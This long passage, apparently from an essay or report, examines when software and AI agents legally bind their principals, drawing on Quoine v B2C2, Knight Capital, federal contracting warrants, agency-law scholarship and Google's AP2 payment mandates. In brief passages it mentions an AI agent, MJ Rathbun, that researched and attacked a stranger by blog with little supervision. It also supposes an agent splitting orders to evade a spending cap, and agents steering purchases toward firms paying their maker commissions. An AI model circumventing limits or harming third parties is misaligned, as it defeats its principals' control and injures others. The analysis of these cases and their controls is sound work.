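In an article about the attack that same week, the news site Ars Technica attributed quotes to Shambaugh that AI had made up. This error was handled very differently from the attack. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh sees this as a system of accountability working properly, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose.

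### Capability, harm and control

Air Canada's chatbot only answered customers' questions on a website and may not have used AI at all, yet it left the airline owing money. MJ Rathbun, an agent that could write code, research a stranger and run a blog, worked for days with little supervision but bound no identifiable principal. Ranking the two systems by either capability or autonomy would therefore give the wrong order for predicting which would create an obligation.

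This comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems differ in almost everything and so fall well short of the matched pair that the first test for a separate axis requires. It also depends on counting the airline's liability for negligence as a form of being bound, which a sceptic need not accept. And an assessor looking at permissions would have identified the airline's problem without a new category, by noting that the chatbot was free to answer questions about fares and asking what a wrong answer would cost.

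Holding Air Canada responsible shifted an existing loss from a passenger to the airline that had caused it. Shambaugh was worse off because no principal was there to answer for the attack. A stronger connection between an AI system and its principal can therefore raise the deployer's risk and lower everyone else's. A single score for the power to bind would hide this unless readers were told whose risk it measured.

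Familiar controls would have prevented much of the harm. Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot's reply, and requiring a human to approve each post would probably have stopped the attack. But Shambaugh also asks for a different kind of measure: ways to identify AI agents and trace them to their owners, liability for operators, and a duty on platforms to enforce both. GitHub could require every account run by software to name a person responsible for it. That would have given Shambaugh someone to contact on the first day, though it would not make an agent more skilled or a post easier to retract.

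## Contracts made by software: Quoine v B2C2 and the dispute over who is bound

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer before buying a ticket, but when two programs trade with each other, the contract may exist before anyone sees the offer or the acceptance. The best-known judgment on such contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It concerns 13 cryptocurrency trades that software made around midnight, at about 250 times the market price.

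### Thirteen trades at midnight

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Quoine itself placed most of the standing offers, so that customers always had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter set the prices of those offers by checking prices on other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to update the Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went out because the alert setting was off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining offers.

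Two of those customers, the trading firm Pulsar and an individual named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few abnormal prices left that they might not be able to repay, so it automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software normally calculated prices from other people's orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program would keep running if it found too few orders to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

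The two customers therefore bought about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin, which they did not have. One of them, Pulsar, owned about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software sold about 3,000 on its behalf because the exchange's designers had not included a check that customers could pay.

At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled all 13 trades that day and moved the currencies back. In the meantime B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

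### Reversed but still binding

B2C2 sued Quoine for cancelling the trades. Quoine's terms stated that once the exchange had filled an order and notified the customer, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this clause bound only its customers. The judges found no such limit in the wording and held that the clause bound Quoine too.

Quoine also relied on a risk notice it had put on its website in March 2017, warning that it might cancel trades based on "an aberrant value". The court held that a company cannot add a term to a contract by posting a document without telling anyone. Even if the notice had been part of the contract, it covered only prices that the system had got wrong, and both sides' orders had gone through as programmed.

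The court ruled, by four votes to one, that Quoine broke its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Quoine had restored the account balances without any apparent technical difficulty, but B2C2 was still entitled to the proceeds of the trades. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 instead had a claim for money, and the court left the amount to be decided later.

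So an act can be undone technically and still bind someone legally. If an assessor had asked Quoine's engineers whether they could reverse a trade, they would truthfully have said yes, but under the terms of service Quoine was liable for doing so. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is still a point about reversibility, since Quoine misjudged the cost of undoing the trades.

It is harder to say who had bound whom. The court held that the sale contracts were directly between B2C2 and the two customers, although neither customer had chosen to buy anything that night. The majority compared the exchange to a messaging app, which carries an agreement between two users without being the agent of either. The comparison fits forced orders less well than ordinary ones, because a messaging app does not write its users' messages. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought Quoine could not have had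 actual authority to sell bitcoin that Pulsar did not own, and questioned whether it had apparent authority. Nobody had argued the point, so the case does not settle it.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but ought to have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. In *Digilandmall*, an earlier Singapore case about a wrong price on a website, the buyers lost because they had known about the error.

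Two algorithms traded ether at 250 times its usual price while no human was watching. A human trader who saw the price would have known that something was wrong, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. The court cited an English case in which an insurer was bound by policies that its software had issued without its knowledge.

The majority looked to the programmer to decide whether there was knowledge of the mistake. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Knowledge gained later, up to the moment of contract, also counts, so a firm that discovers the other side's mistake and lets its software keep running cannot rely on its earlier ignorance.

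Boonen passed this test. He had wanted to keep his program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he had not considered a trade at that price a real possibility. He had also lowered the price twice, first from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. In any case, the majority thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract.

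Mance objected that this test ignores the market in which a trade happens. Boonen would have failed it only if he had extraordinary foresight or believed that nobody could ever sensibly pay his price. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told what was happening, and the answer was clear from B2C2's own email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

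The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without any right to review the results, and that a court should not give them one afterwards. Traders do need to know whether a trade will stand, especially if they resell what they buy within minutes. Mance answered this point too, saying that a court could refuse to undo a trade once an innocent third party had an interest in it.

Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but it would be harder to apply to a price three times the market rate than to one 250 times the rate. The majority's rule at least gives exchanges a clear reason to write a proper cancellation clause.

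Both sides were discussing deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model does not fit that description well. The bakery's owner gives it a goal in a sentence or two, another company's training shapes most of what it does next, and neither of them has considered the specific offer it will accept. The trial judge expected the law to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". Until then, a court could start from the majority's remark that the knowledge of the person running the software also counts. If the bakery's owner sees the agent exploiting a supplier's misplaced decimal point and lets it continue, the owner has the relevant knowledge.

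### Rules that attribute a program's acts to people

Legislators dealt with part of this problem long before language models. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted, provides that the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The Act uses "electronic agent" to mean any automated program that acts without human review, not an agent in the legal sense. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

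Under Section 14, a party cannot avoid a contract just by arguing that no human meant to make it. Ordinary contract law still determines whether one program's message was an offer and the other's an acceptance, so not every exchange between programs is a contract.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a text from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) that countries can adopt, goes further. It addresses UNCITRAL's worry, set out in a draft guide to the text, that the output of an autonomous AI system may be difficult to explain and to trace to the will of any particular party.

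Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose act something is. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Neither rule requires finding a will behind the act. UNCITRAL adds that nobody can escape attribution solely because "the outcome was unexpected". The bakery therefore could not disown an order for 900 sacks of flour just by showing that the agent had never placed such an order before.

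Article 7 expressly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, though. The two bakeries whose agents emailed identical acceptances would each be treated as having sent its own email. But Article 7 would not make the second bakery's email an order, because its supplier knew the email lacked the required signature.

In outline, Article 8, on unexpected actions, says the other party may not rely on an automated act if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The first condition would be easy to meet in a case like *Quoine*, because Pulsar could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The second raises the issue that divided the judges, because it depends on what a firm "should have known" while its staff were asleep. The wording seems closer to Mance's reasonable-trader test than to the majority's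 inquiry into one programmer's state of mind.

The UN General Assembly passed its resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote on 4 December 2024. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. The enactments in over a hundred jurisdictions that the UN Information Service (2024) mentions are of UNCITRAL's older texts on electronic commerce. Businesses that don't want to wait could write similar rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

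Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making. Defendants may still raise other defences, including that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The rule also does not create contracts, so a bakery sued over an order could still argue that it never had a contract with the supplier.

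### Tool, agent or something in between

These rules all apply to the person behind the software, whatever the software's legal status. Legal scholars disagree about that status, and the disagreement affects which questions a court would ask.

DeMott takes the strictest view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). For DeMott, agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and is the legal agent of neither. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes loyalty, submits to the principal's control and can be liable for losses, which requires assets. Software meets none of these conditions, and making it more sophisticated would not change that, because only a legislature can make something a legal person. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews the article and mostly agrees with it.

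The main objection is that a tool does not use discretion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) collects the arguments of scholars who say that agency law was made for intermediaries who decide for themselves how to carry out a task and sometimes depart from their instructions. Kolt also points out that the Restatement calls computer programs instrumentalities only "at present" and cites a single article in support.

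DeMott's view still describes current law more accurately. An AI agent may do a purchasing clerk's work, but it owes the bakery no duty of loyalty and cannot repay the bakery's losses.

DeMott still sees a possible role for agency law, since apparent authority could be a reason to hold a business liable if it holds out software to the public as able to deal for it. Mik doubts this because, if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway and the doctrine is redundant. Apparent authority also assumes that the customer perceives a principal and a separate agent, but someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of it all as Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well when the software works out of sight or deals only with another program.

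Mik's second point is a good one for shop websites. The first is less convincing, because courts would still have to ask the question behind apparent authority even if they dropped the label. Suppose the bakery's agent orders $900 of flour when its limit is $500. If the agent is only a tool, the order looks like the bakery's own and the limit is irrelevant. But a supplier who knew about the limit should not be able to enforce the order. To refuse enforcement, a court has to ask what the bakery had led the supplier to believe, whether it calls this apparent authority or the ordinary interpretation of an offer.

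The choice of label would matter more in a case like *Quoine*. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent knows, so if the software were an agent, a court would not need to search for a programmer. DeMott notes that this could simplify litigation, but that a deployer might also be deemed to know everything its AI had processed. Mik adds that knowledge stored in a neural network's weights is difficult to extract. This is less of a problem if the agent has written in its log that the supplier's price must be a typing error, but Kolt cautions that such written reasoning may not reflect how the system really operates.

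Kolt agrees that AI agents are apparently not agents in law, but calls them actors rather than mere tools, and uses agency law to find problems. In one of Kolt's examples, an AI agent is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, but not which platform to use, what it may buy or how it may treat customers. Human agents get instructions with the same kinds of gaps, and the law expects them to interpret those instructions reasonably and sometimes to go back and ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask too.

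Kolt's other remedies apply to people. They include identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, logs of what it did, and liability for whoever could best have prevented the harm and can afford to remedy it.

Agency law is an awkward guide here, as Kolt partly concedes. It relies on pay, supervision and penalties to discipline human agents, and these may not work on software. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongful acts also depends on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. Kolt avoids this problem by declining to apply the doctrine directly. But DeMott warns against drawing on agency law selectively, and the warning has some force, because a scholar who keeps only the rules that give good results must be relying on something other than agency law to justify the selection.

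Desai and Riedl also read agency law as a list of harms to avoid, but propose engineering remedies. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. If a shop's API has no request for changing a price, an agent that uses it cannot change one, even if it misunderstands its instructions. They would also train AI agents to respect duties that computer scientists have neglected, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and to explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

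*Quoine* shows both the value and the weakness of this approach. A check on customers' balances or an alert about the broken Quoter would have prevented nearly all of the damage. Software limits take effect before any harm occurs, while the lawsuit took almost three years to reach a final ruling on liability. But the exchange's system was built to accept every order it received that night. An interface can reject unrecognised requests, but it will accept a ruinous one in the correct form unless a designer has anticipated that particular danger.

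The software's design also does not determine who pays when it fails. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured those prices, which was a decision about the firm's obligations rather than its software.

Lee argues that AI agents have "shadow principals", a phrase that refers to interests behind an agent other than those of the user who instructs it. These interests are a concern because, as Kolt notes, profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. An agent that buys flour might favour suppliers that pay its maker a commission.

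Influence does not make someone a principal, however. Under the Restatement, a principal agrees that another person will act on its behalf and under its control. If a developer's hidden preference sends the bakery to an overpriced mill, the idea of a shadow principal helps explain why the bakery may have a complaint against the developer. But the mill has a contract only with the bakery, so it cannot bill the developer.

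### Where the power is located

If the law treats an AI agent's act as the deployer's, the agent seems to have no power of its own to measure. We can examine this more exactly by changing one part of *Quoine* at a time.

B2C2's program only followed fixed rules, yet its trades created an obligation of about 3,093 bitcoin. A far more capable program that placed the same orders on the same exchange would have created the same obligation. Capability did not affect whether the trades were binding, though a more capable program might have detected that the price was absurd and not traded.

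The outcome could have been different with the same two programs. If Quoine had properly notified its customers of a broad right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, it could have reversed these 13 without breaking its contract. If Mance's view had prevailed over the majority's, the trades would have been voidable under the existing terms.

The power to bind is therefore a property of the deployment and the law that applies to it, so a developer cannot rate it before releasing a model. The bakery can rate it, but only for a particular supplier, set of terms and country. The model still affects the risk, because a less reliable model will use the power badly more often.

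A sceptic can use the attribution rules to argue against a separate axis. If every automated act counts as the act of the agent's user, every agent would get the same rating on this axis, and the rating would be useless. An assessor would learn more by asking which messages the agent can send and how much it can spend.

This is wrong because attribution does not settle everything. The two bakeries' emails would both be attributed to their senders, but only one would create a debt. In *Quoine*, about 3,080 bitcoin depended on whether the exchange could cancel the trades, which in turn depended largely on what its terms of service allowed. An assessor could have found that problem under the heading of reversibility, but only by reading the contract as well as testing the software.

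## How institutions limit binding power: US contracting officers and Knight Capital

No limit stopped Quoine's software from spending about 3,000 bitcoin that its customers did not have. Some institutions deliberately set such limits rather than rely on the skill of the person or program that acts. The US government gives its contracting officers written certificates that state what they may sign. American securities rules require stockbrokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. Knight Capital, a broker whose checks were inadequate, lost more than $460 million in 2012.

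### Who can sign for the US government

Federal agencies buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that nearly all agencies have adopted a model text while the formal rulemaking continues. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, tells its contracting officers to follow the model text instead of the codified version. In June 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) announced the first of three batches of proposed rules to carry out the rewrite.

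The model text, *FAR Overhaul*, allows only contracting officers to sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. An agency appoints each officer with a certificate, usually called a warrant, which must state any limits on the officer's authority beyond those set by law. A warrant can cap the value of the contracts an officer may sign. Agencies can also let ordinary employees make very small purchases for their own work, which requires a written appointment but no warrant.

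The FAR's dollar thresholds count the whole value of a deal, including any options to extend it. By that measure, the bakery's flour contract is a $24,000 commitment, even though each delivery costs only $2,000. A spending cap applied to one delivery at a time would leave most of that commitment uncounted.

Contracting officers must meet government training standards to get a warrant, but skill alone gives nobody the power to sign. Many contracts also have a contracting officer's representative, a trained and certified person who monitors the work and may well understand it better than the officer does. The representative cannot change the price, quality, quantity or delivery terms. The letter of appointment must include a warning that the representative may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The contractor gets a copy and so learns where the representative's authority ends, which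 is what the art collector failed to tell the auction house.

Under the rules proposed in June 2026, two contracting officers with the same training could have different powers depending on where they work. An officer at the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard could approve a contract without competition up to $10 million, Wiley reports, while an officer at any other agency could approve one only up to $900,000. These limits apply only to contracts awarded without competition.

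### The farmers who trusted a local committee

In March 1945 some Idaho farmers applied for government crop insurance. They told a local committee, which acted for the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, that 400 of their 460 acres of spring wheat were on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. The application did not mention the reseeding, and the Corporation accepted it. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the Corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

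The farmers lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and he assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But he held that anyone who deals with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that its agent has authority, even if the agent does not know the limits of that authority. The Corporation had published its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the law treats publication there as notice to everyone.

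The majority reasoned that Congress sets the conditions for spending public money and courts must observe them. If a local committee's mistake could bind the Treasury, officials could spend money on things that Congress had never agreed to cover.

Justice Jackson thought it absurd to suppose that farmers read the Federal Register, and said that one who did would never have time to plant. The majority had quoted an old saying that people must "turn square corners" when they deal with the government, but Jackson saw "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street". His objection seems strongest when, as in this case, the citizen disclosed everything and the government's agent gave the wrong answer.

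Apparent authority, the rule under which Rachael had to pay for Sam's batteries, therefore does not bind the federal government, and the supplier bears the loss. CustomsMobile's *301.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* reproduces a Department of Health and Human Services rule warning contractors that they take a risk if they follow directions from any federal official other than the contracting officer. A supplier may even have to return money it has already received. In OpenJurist's *United States v. Zenith-Godley Company*, an appeals court relied on *Merrill* to uphold orders in eight lawsuits for the return of government payments for butter. The government said nobody had authority to make those payments.

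Desai and Riedl warned that third parties would stop dealing with agents if principals could disown their contracts. Suppliers still sell to the US government, even though it can disown contracts that exceed its officers' limits, perhaps because it is an enormous customer and puts those limits in writing. A bakery that disowned its agent's orders would have neither advantage. Suppliers also need to be able to find the limits. A sentence in the codified FAR requires agencies to make information about them readily available to the public, but the model text omits that sentence.

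*Merrill* also makes a warrant an effective limit on the government's exposure. If a contracting officer with a $100,000 warrant signs for $300,000, the government can generally refuse to honour the contract, whatever the supplier believed. The officer's permission and power therefore have nearly the same limits, and an assessor can learn most of the government's exposure by reading the warrant. This supports the sceptic, but only for the government. Rachael's private instruction to Sam gave her no such protection, and a company that wrote its AI agent a similar warrant without telling suppliers would be in the same position.

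### Approving an unauthorised deal afterwards

Officials sometimes make deals they have no authority to make. An Environmental Protection Agency rule, available on FindLaw, lists examples such as ordering supplies, adding new work to a contract and telling a contractor to hire a particular subcontractor. The FAR calls such a deal an unauthorised commitment if it is not binding solely because the official lacked authority.

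A senior procurement official can ratify the deal, but the model text sets several conditions:

- The government has accepted the goods or services, or has otherwise benefited.
- The official who ratifies the deal has the authority to enter into contracts.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorised contracting officer had made it.
- A contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable and recommends payment, and a government lawyer agrees.
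- Money is available now and was available when the official made the deal.

This rule is much stricter than the private rule in the sofa example. A supplier could deliver useful goods at a fair price and still have its claim fail because the agency had no funds on the day of the order. The supplier may then have to pursue a claim through other procedures.

The rules are strict because a warrant's limits would mean little if approval were automatic. The codified version, *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, forbids agencies to use the procedure in a way that encourages unauthorised deals. However, LexBlog notes that ratification can be implicit. A tribunal can find that an agency has ratified a deal but cannot ratify one itself.

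The government can ratify a good bargain and decline to ratify a bad one, a choice its supplier lacks. The fair-price condition makes this less one-sided, since the government pays a fair price for what it keeps.

None of these rules was written with AI agents in mind. According to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026), no federal acquisition rule yet governs how agencies can use AI to evaluate bids. Accepting a bid is a separate step, though, and under the model text only contracting officers may sign. A supplier that receives an order from an agency's AI agent would be wise to ask which officer authorised it.

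### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of unintended trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

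Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the market. SMARS could split one large "parent" order into many smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

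In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to begin. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check. When orders with the flag reached that server, they started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

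Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code. In about 45 minutes they produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own and would have to buy. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading had started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That left the old code active on those servers too, and more orders went wrong.

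Power Peg was crude, broken software, less capable than the code Knight meant to run. It could commit Knight to trades because its server was connected to the market. On an isolated test server, the same code could have sent the same millions of orders without creating any debt. The case clearly separates binding power from capability, but not from permission, since a sceptic can describe the market connection as technical access that Knight gave to a program without enough restrictions.

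### Limits that apply before each order

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers a broker's trades with its own money as well as its customers' trades. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to do two things before orders enter the market:

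- Block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Block orders that are clearly mistaken because of their price or size, or because they appear to duplicate earlier orders.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

Knight's limits did not stop orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Knight's main monitoring tool tracked trades after they had happened. It relied on a person to watch the screen, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from.

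The unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have had to be far higher because Knight traded so much every day. But if the positions grew steadily, even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders in less than a minute and a half.

The type of limit matters too. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order might have let nearly all of them through. Only a limit on the running total, or a check for duplicates, would have caught them. Knight did have position limits for some trading groups, but these did not count orders that were still waiting to be filled.

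The rule had been in force for a year but did not prevent the accident. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply, and had not noticed the difference. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

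The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could also have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. But a limit on orders works even against mistakes that nobody has thought of. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a drill, and it responded by fixing that particular problem.

### A simple measure of exposure

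A deployer can estimate how much a runaway system could cost by multiplying four numbers:

**Exposure = commitments per minute × average loss on each × minutes until stopped × share that cannot be cancelled**

Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of about $115 a trade. The last number in the calculation has to be 1 because the $460 million loss already accounts for any cancellations, and they would otherwise be counted twice. The result has to be $460 million because the average loss was calculated from that total. The calculation is useful for estimating what would have happened if one number had been different.

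Suppose the bakery's agent misreads a stock report one night and starts ordering flour from every mill it can find. It places one $500 order a minute from 10 p.m. until the owner arrives at 6 a.m. When the bakery tries to cancel, 40% of the mills refuse. It can resell their flour at a 30% discount, so it loses $150 on each of those orders.

| Case | Commitments per minute | Average loss | Minutes | Share that cannot be cancelled | Exposure |
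|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, as it happened | 89,000 | $115 | 45 | 1 (cancellations already counted) | about $460 million |
| Knight, stopped after one minute | 89,000 | $115 | 1 | 1 | about $10 million |
| Bakery, stopped in the morning | 1 | $150 | 480 | 0.4 | $28,800 |
| Bakery, stopped after an hour | 1 | $150 | 60 | 0.4 | $3,600 |

A cap of ten orders a night would reduce the bakery's exposure to $600, even if the owner slept until noon. Because the cap limits the number of commitments, the exposure no longer depends on how fast orders are placed or how quickly someone notices.

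These figures are rough. Knight's loss probably did not grow evenly, because a large unwanted position is harder to get rid of than a small one, so stopping after a minute might have cost less than $10 million. The formula also assumes that every commitment is a mistake and does not estimate how likely the system is to fail. It works badly for rare, large commitments. If the bakery's agent signs one five-year lease, the rate per minute is meaningless, and the owner needs to know the cost of that lease.

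The formula also leaves out losses to other people. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Most of the formula is familiar, as a sceptic might point out. The minutes until someone stops the agent depend largely on its autonomy, the share of commitments that cannot be cancelled is a measure of reversibility, and permissions can limit the rate and size of orders. The remaining element is the decision about which acts count as commitments, which can change the result completely. If an official without a warrant places a hundred orders, the government's exposure under *Merrill* is close to zero, though the suppliers may lose a great deal, whereas if a private buyer with apparent authority sends the same orders, the employer pays. Anyone using the formula therefore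 needs to start with a separate legal judgment about which acts are binding, and to specify whose loss is being measured.

### Which controls would work for AI agents

A contracting officer's warrant works partly because the officer is trained and can lose the appointment for poor work. Federal employees who make unauthorised commitments also face discipline. An AI agent has no career or savings to protect. An agency could issue one a certificate with a $10,000 limit, but the certificate alone would give the agent no reason to stay within that limit.

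Parts of the system could still carry over to AI agents. Tests can partly replace training, although a model that passes them may still fail in an unusual case. A deployer can also make a named employee accountable for the agent's commitments, much as the Market Access Rule makes a chief executive accountable for a broker's software. But Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate without noticing the defect, so a signature helps only if the signer has the time and knowledge to check what they are signing.

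Automatic limits do not depend on motives. Knight's software, like an AI agent, had no career to lose, but a working limit would have blocked its orders whatever their cause. Brokers' controls are therefore a better model for AI agents than contracting officers' warrants. Signed spending limits for AI agents apply a similar idea to payments.

Stock trading makes such limits unusually easy to apply, however. An order has a quantity and a price that software can use, and the broker can check each order before it goes to the market. The bakery's agent might write to a mill, "We'll take whatever you can spare this spring." A program would have to guess the cost of that commitment before adding it to a running total. The owner could solve this by telling every mill that only numbered orders from the bakery's purchasing system are binding, and setting the limit inside that system.

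An AI agent may also look for ways around a limit, which Power Peg could not do. If the owner caps each order at $500 and the agent's goal is to keep the bakery supplied, it might split a $900 order in two. A daily limit on the total would stop that if it also counted orders the mills had accepted but not yet delivered.

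## Payments and access control: signed mandates and authority records

A limit on the bakery's flour orders is useful only if a computer checks each order against it. Most systems first run two simpler checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, usually from a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines whether that user or program may call a particular function, such as "place order". The bakery's agent could pass both checks and still order a year's supply of rye flour the owner did not want.

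Some authorisation software also evaluates the exact parameters of a request (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Intent to Execution Grant*), so a rule could refuse every order above $500. But unless its designers add further rules, the software does not determine whether approval of one version of an order covers a later version, or when an approval has gone out of date.

Even a detailed rule can leave the principal's wishes unclear. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a system that records permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies. The record does not settle whether the agent may change brands, take out a subscription or pay extra for fast delivery.

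### Speaking for someone and dividing the work

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe when one party's statements count as another's. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber defined a relation they called "speaks for":

**If A speaks for B, and A says s, then a computer may conclude that B says s.**

The "speaks for" relation can form a chain. If a key speaks for the agent that holds it, and the agent speaks for the bakery, a mill's server can treat an order signed with that key as the bakery's order.

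This closely resembles binding, but it is a rule about what a computer should accept, and a court might still find that the bakery owes nothing. The plain relation is also very broad, since an agent that speaks for the bakery without restriction can order a sack of flour or sign a lease on a new shop. Lampson and colleagues therefore allowed for limited roles, so the agent might speak for the bakery only as its flour buyer, though the owner still has to decide what a flour buyer may do.

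*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes separation of duty, a control against business fraud in which different people must carry out different steps of a transaction. One employee approves a purchase order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice, and a fourth pays only if the other three steps are in order, so a dishonest buyer would need accomplices.

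A bakery that gives all four steps to one AI agent loses this protection. Giving them to four copies of the same model may not restore it, because a misleading invoice that fools one copy could well fool the others.

### A purchase under Google's payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a narrow form of "speaks for" to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for payments an agent makes after its user has left. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards.

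The rules may still change. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's contribution, Verifiable Intent. In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the EMV payment specifications, published a separate draft framework for card payments by agents.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. A shopping agent finds the goods, a merchant sells them, a credential provider supplies the payment details, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in an app, which must not rely on a language model. Every check must run in deterministic code, even if the business that runs it uses an AI agent for other work.

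A mandate here is a signed record of what the user has authorised. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed mandate covers one particular purchase.

| Mandate | What it states | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Conditions on what the agent may buy | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on payment, such as a budget | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
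| Closed Checkout Mandate | One final basket of goods | As above if the user is present; otherwise the agent | The merchant |
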